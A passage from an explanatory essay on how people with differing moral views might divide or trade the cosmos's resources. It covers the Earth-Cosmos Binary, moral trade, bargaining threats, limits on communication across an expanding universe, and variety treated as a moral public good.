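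Baum and Owe, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, call their version the *Earth-Cosmos Binary*. It would preserve Earth and some region around it and optimise the rest of the cosmos for some conception of moral value. They leave open where to draw the boundary and what to optimise for, so the rest could be hedonium or something much more varied.

They argue that each side would lose little by compromising, and that a compromise could also prevent a war. People who disagree about what to do with the cosmos might fight over it, perhaps with nuclear weapons, and destroy civilisation before it did anything in space. Preserving Earth is also a hedge against technical failure. If an AI that we told to maximise happiness filled the cosmos with smiley faces instead, we would still have Earth.

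Someone who thinks we should create as much value as possible will see no reason to exempt our planet. Baum and Owe have some sympathy for this objection, since they think it is wrong to favour a species just for being that species. They call their case for the binary strong but not definitive. Another objection is that Earth's creatures and the optimised beings might both do better living side by side. The optimised beings could help us solve our problems, and might enjoy having us as pets. Baum and Owe reply that this would hardly preserve Earth, and that such beings might enjoy Earth even more as a wildlife reserve.

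If people also disagree about what to optimise for, Baum and Owe suggest dividing the rest of the cosmos among the factions, though not necessarily equally. This could produce a little variety even if no faction wanted any. A hundred factions that each copied their favourite state would create only a hundred kinds of life.

Shulman and Bostrom consider a similar split between humans and super-beneficiaries, digital minds that get far more welfare from the same resources than humans do. Suppose humans receive 0.01 per cent of all resources and the digital minds receive the rest. On the total view, this is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the digital minds everything. From an ordinary human perspective, it may be at least 90 per cent as desirable as giving humans everything, because 0.01 per cent would still make us vastly richer than we are now. If the resources were 20 billion galaxies,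 our share would be 2 million.

They think this arrangement would be hard to maintain. Digital minds could soon outnumber us, and if each had a vote, they would control taxes and property. An equal basic income for everyone could fall below what a human needs to survive. One solution would be to create a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement and will design their successors to want the same.

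Some of the necessary rules seem fair. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, we would probably limit how many they made, so it seems reasonable to limit how fast digital minds copy themselves. It is less clear whether we may design minds to consent to the rules. Parents teach their children to respect existing institutions, but genetically engineering children to do so would be much more controversial. Hedonium might avoid this problem if its minds were too simple to have political views, though humans would then depend on the goodwill of whoever ran the hardware.

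### When moral trade pays

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines the term as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one of his examples, Victoria cares strongly about animals and Paul about global poverty. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. Neither would have done this without the deal, but each thinks it makes the world better. The *default* is what would happen without a deal, and a trade is possible if both sides prefer some other option to the default.

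Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) applies this idea to the cosmos. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and need only the Milky Way for it, while a minority accepts the total view. If the minority gets all the other galaxies, both groups come very close to the best future they can imagine. The majority might agree to this in return for quite a small favour, because it has little use for the other galaxies.

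Trade can also work well when the sides want different things. One group may want star systems with habitable rocky planets, while another can use any matter. Some people may care more about nearby galaxies, or about having resources soon. Others may accept several distant galaxies that aliens might already occupy in exchange for one safe galaxy.

The gains are much smaller when both sides want the same resources without limit. Suppose each side has half of the galaxies and sees no value in what the other does with its half. Each then scores 0.5. They could do better by using all the galaxies for a *hybrid good*, something both value, such as a society that is blissful and wise. But the hybrid has to score above 0.5 on both views for both sides to gain, and even a perfect one would only double each side's score.

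Hedonists and people who value variety might compromise on a population of many different minds, all nearly as blissful as hedonium. In the earlier example with three types of life, the best mixture kept about 90 per cent of the possible welfare. If hedonium were a thousand times more efficient than anything else, the hedonists would do better to keep their own half and fill it with hedonium.

Two hedonists may find it harder to trade than a hedonist and someone who values variety. If both hedonists want every galaxy, each for a different kind of hedonium, they have little to offer each other. Someone who values variety and gains less from each additional galaxy can give up galaxies they barely need.

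The timing of a bargain therefore matters. Many people today would be satisfied with a tiny share of the cosmos, because they mainly want comfort and security for themselves and their families. Forethought expects that once they have these, the things they still want may be ones they value without limit, such as more copies of themselves. They would then be much harder to satisfy.

### What can break a bargain

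In these examples, neither side thinks the other's share is worse than nothing. Now suppose one side thinks a galaxy of hedonium is as bad as a varied galaxy is good, and the other thinks the reverse. An equal split is then worth zero to both, and moving a galaxy from one use to the other helps one side exactly as much as it hurts the other.

The two sides can still trade if they agree about something else. Ord imagines two colleagues who each plan to give $1,000 to charities on opposite sides of a gun control debate. They would both rather send all $2,000 to Oxfam than cancel each other out. Similarly, the two sides could agree to fill the galaxies with copies of an improved Earth, if both think such copies are at least somewhat good. But some people may think it is wrong to take part in creating hedonium, whatever they get in return. A majority that felt this way could ban hedonium everywhere,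 even though the minority would have given up a great deal for a few galaxies.

Threats could do more damage than a failed negotiation. Forethought gives the example of Alice, who doesn't care about animals and threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob, who does care, gives her some of his resources. Even a few such threats, if carried out, could ruin an otherwise excellent future. If pain takes far fewer resources to produce than pleasure, turning even 1 per cent of the cosmos into dolorium could outweigh the rest. Forethought isn't sure that the groups would agree on a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that the system would last.

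What each side gets also depends on what it could do without an agreement. If hedonists control 99 per cent of the galaxies and the other side also values resources without limit, the other side can't expect to get much more than 1 per cent of what it wants. But if its returns diminish as on the curve in the table, 1 per cent of the galaxies is enough for half the possible value. Unequal power is therefore worst for small groups whose returns don't diminish and for views that no negotiator holds, and the beings that the agreement would create can't take part in the negotiation either.

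Bargaining can give people an incentive to behave badly beforehand. Ord notes that someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Similarly, a group might claim galaxies it doesn't want, or announce an objectionable plan for them, so that others will buy it out. Ord replies that people would stop offering to pay if they thought their offers made things worse overall.

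Finally, each side has to trust both that the other is keeping its promise and that the other wouldn't have done the same thing anyway, a distinction Ord makes. Paul might have given up meat without Victoria's money, and even he may not know whether he would have. Forethought expects superintelligence to make "iron-clad contracts" possible, which would help prevent broken promises.

Even so, nobody could monitor most of the cosmos from Earth. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates how much of it could ever send a message home. On today's scale, a light signal leaving now could eventually travel about 16.6 billion light years, and the expansion of space puts anything further away out of reach. If settlers travel at a fraction v of the speed of light, the journey uses up part of this distance and the message home uses up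 more. The share of the settled volume that could send even one message home is

1 / (1 + v)³

If settlers travel at about 26 per cent of the speed of light, half of the region they can reach is close enough to send a message back to the Milky Way. If they travel close to the speed of light, only an eighth is, and people in the Milky Way would never find out whether settlers in the other seven eighths had built hedonium, a varied civilisation or nothing at all. Communication is much easier with nearby galaxies, and the nearest large one outside our own group could exchange up to about 2,770 messages with us. In the distant regions, any enforcement would have to depend on the settlers' own motives or on machines they brought with them. Settlers too far away to send us a message are also too far away to attack us, which is some comfort for the Milky Way.

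### Variety as a moral public good

People who all value variety might still fail to produce it. If they all come to want the same kind of life, each group may choose that life even though they would all prefer an agreement to live differently from one another. In a follow-up to Forethought's draft on the Saturation View, MacAskill therefore suggests that variety could be a *moral public good*, something many people want to exist for moral reasons and would like others to provide.

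Suppose there are ten groups. A group gets 10 from the best kind of life and 9 from any other kind. Every group also values variety a little, and gains 0.2 for each kind of life in the universe beyond the first. If each group that gives up the best life chooses a different alternative, the payoffs are:

| Groups that give up the best life | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each group that keeps it |
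|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10.0 |
| 1 | 9.2 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| 6 | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| 9 | 10.8 | 11.8 |

A group that switches loses 1 and gets back only 0.2, so it is better off keeping the best life whatever the others do. But if all ten keep it, each gets 10, whereas if nine switched, those nine would each get 10.8 and the tenth would get 11.8. The tenth has no reason to switch, because that would eliminate the best kind of life without increasing the number of kinds.

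The problem arises only if the groups value variety moderately. A group that valued each new kind of life at more than 1 would switch without an agreement. If each new kind were worth less than about 0.11, even the full spread wouldn't compensate the groups that switched. Variety is worth nothing to a hedonist, so she would have to receive something else in return for switching.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a larger game of the same kind. A million people each own a galaxy, and each values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as a good that everybody shares. If each acts separately, they all simulate themselves. If they all produce the shared good, each gets a million times as much of something they value a thousandth as much, which leaves them a thousand times better off. This gain is far larger than the doubling that two sides can get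 from a hybrid good, and it doesn't depend on diminishing returns.

Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts would be enough to secure them. If a contract needs every group's signature, a single stubborn or confused group can block it. If it needs fewer, each group will hope that others sign instead. In the game above, six groups could make an agreement that left them all slightly better off, but the four outside it would gain much more. A group might even edit out its taste for variety before the talks began, so that nobody would ask it to contribute.

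Governments usually pay for public goods through taxes, which would work here. If a government charged 0.9 for keeping the best life, nine groups would switch and one would pay. Dividing the 0.9 among the nine would leave all ten groups with 10.9. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely while keeping some government that can tax people for the goods they vote for. But no government could collect taxes from settlers it can't hear from. Besides deciding who switches, the groups would also have to agree before leaving on which life each will live. If nine groups independently chose the same second-best life, the universe would contain only two kinds of life, and each of the nine would get 9.2.

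Another possibility is *evidential cooperation*. If distant groups reason very much as we do, our choice is evidence of theirs. Suppose all ten groups pick at random from the same list of ten kinds of life. On average, they will end up with about 6.5 different kinds and a payoff of 10.2 each, slightly more than if they had all chosen the best life. The groups can do this without a contract or any communication, but they have to treat their own choice as evidence about the others. Many decision theorists think such evidence is no reason to act when the choice can't affect what the others do.
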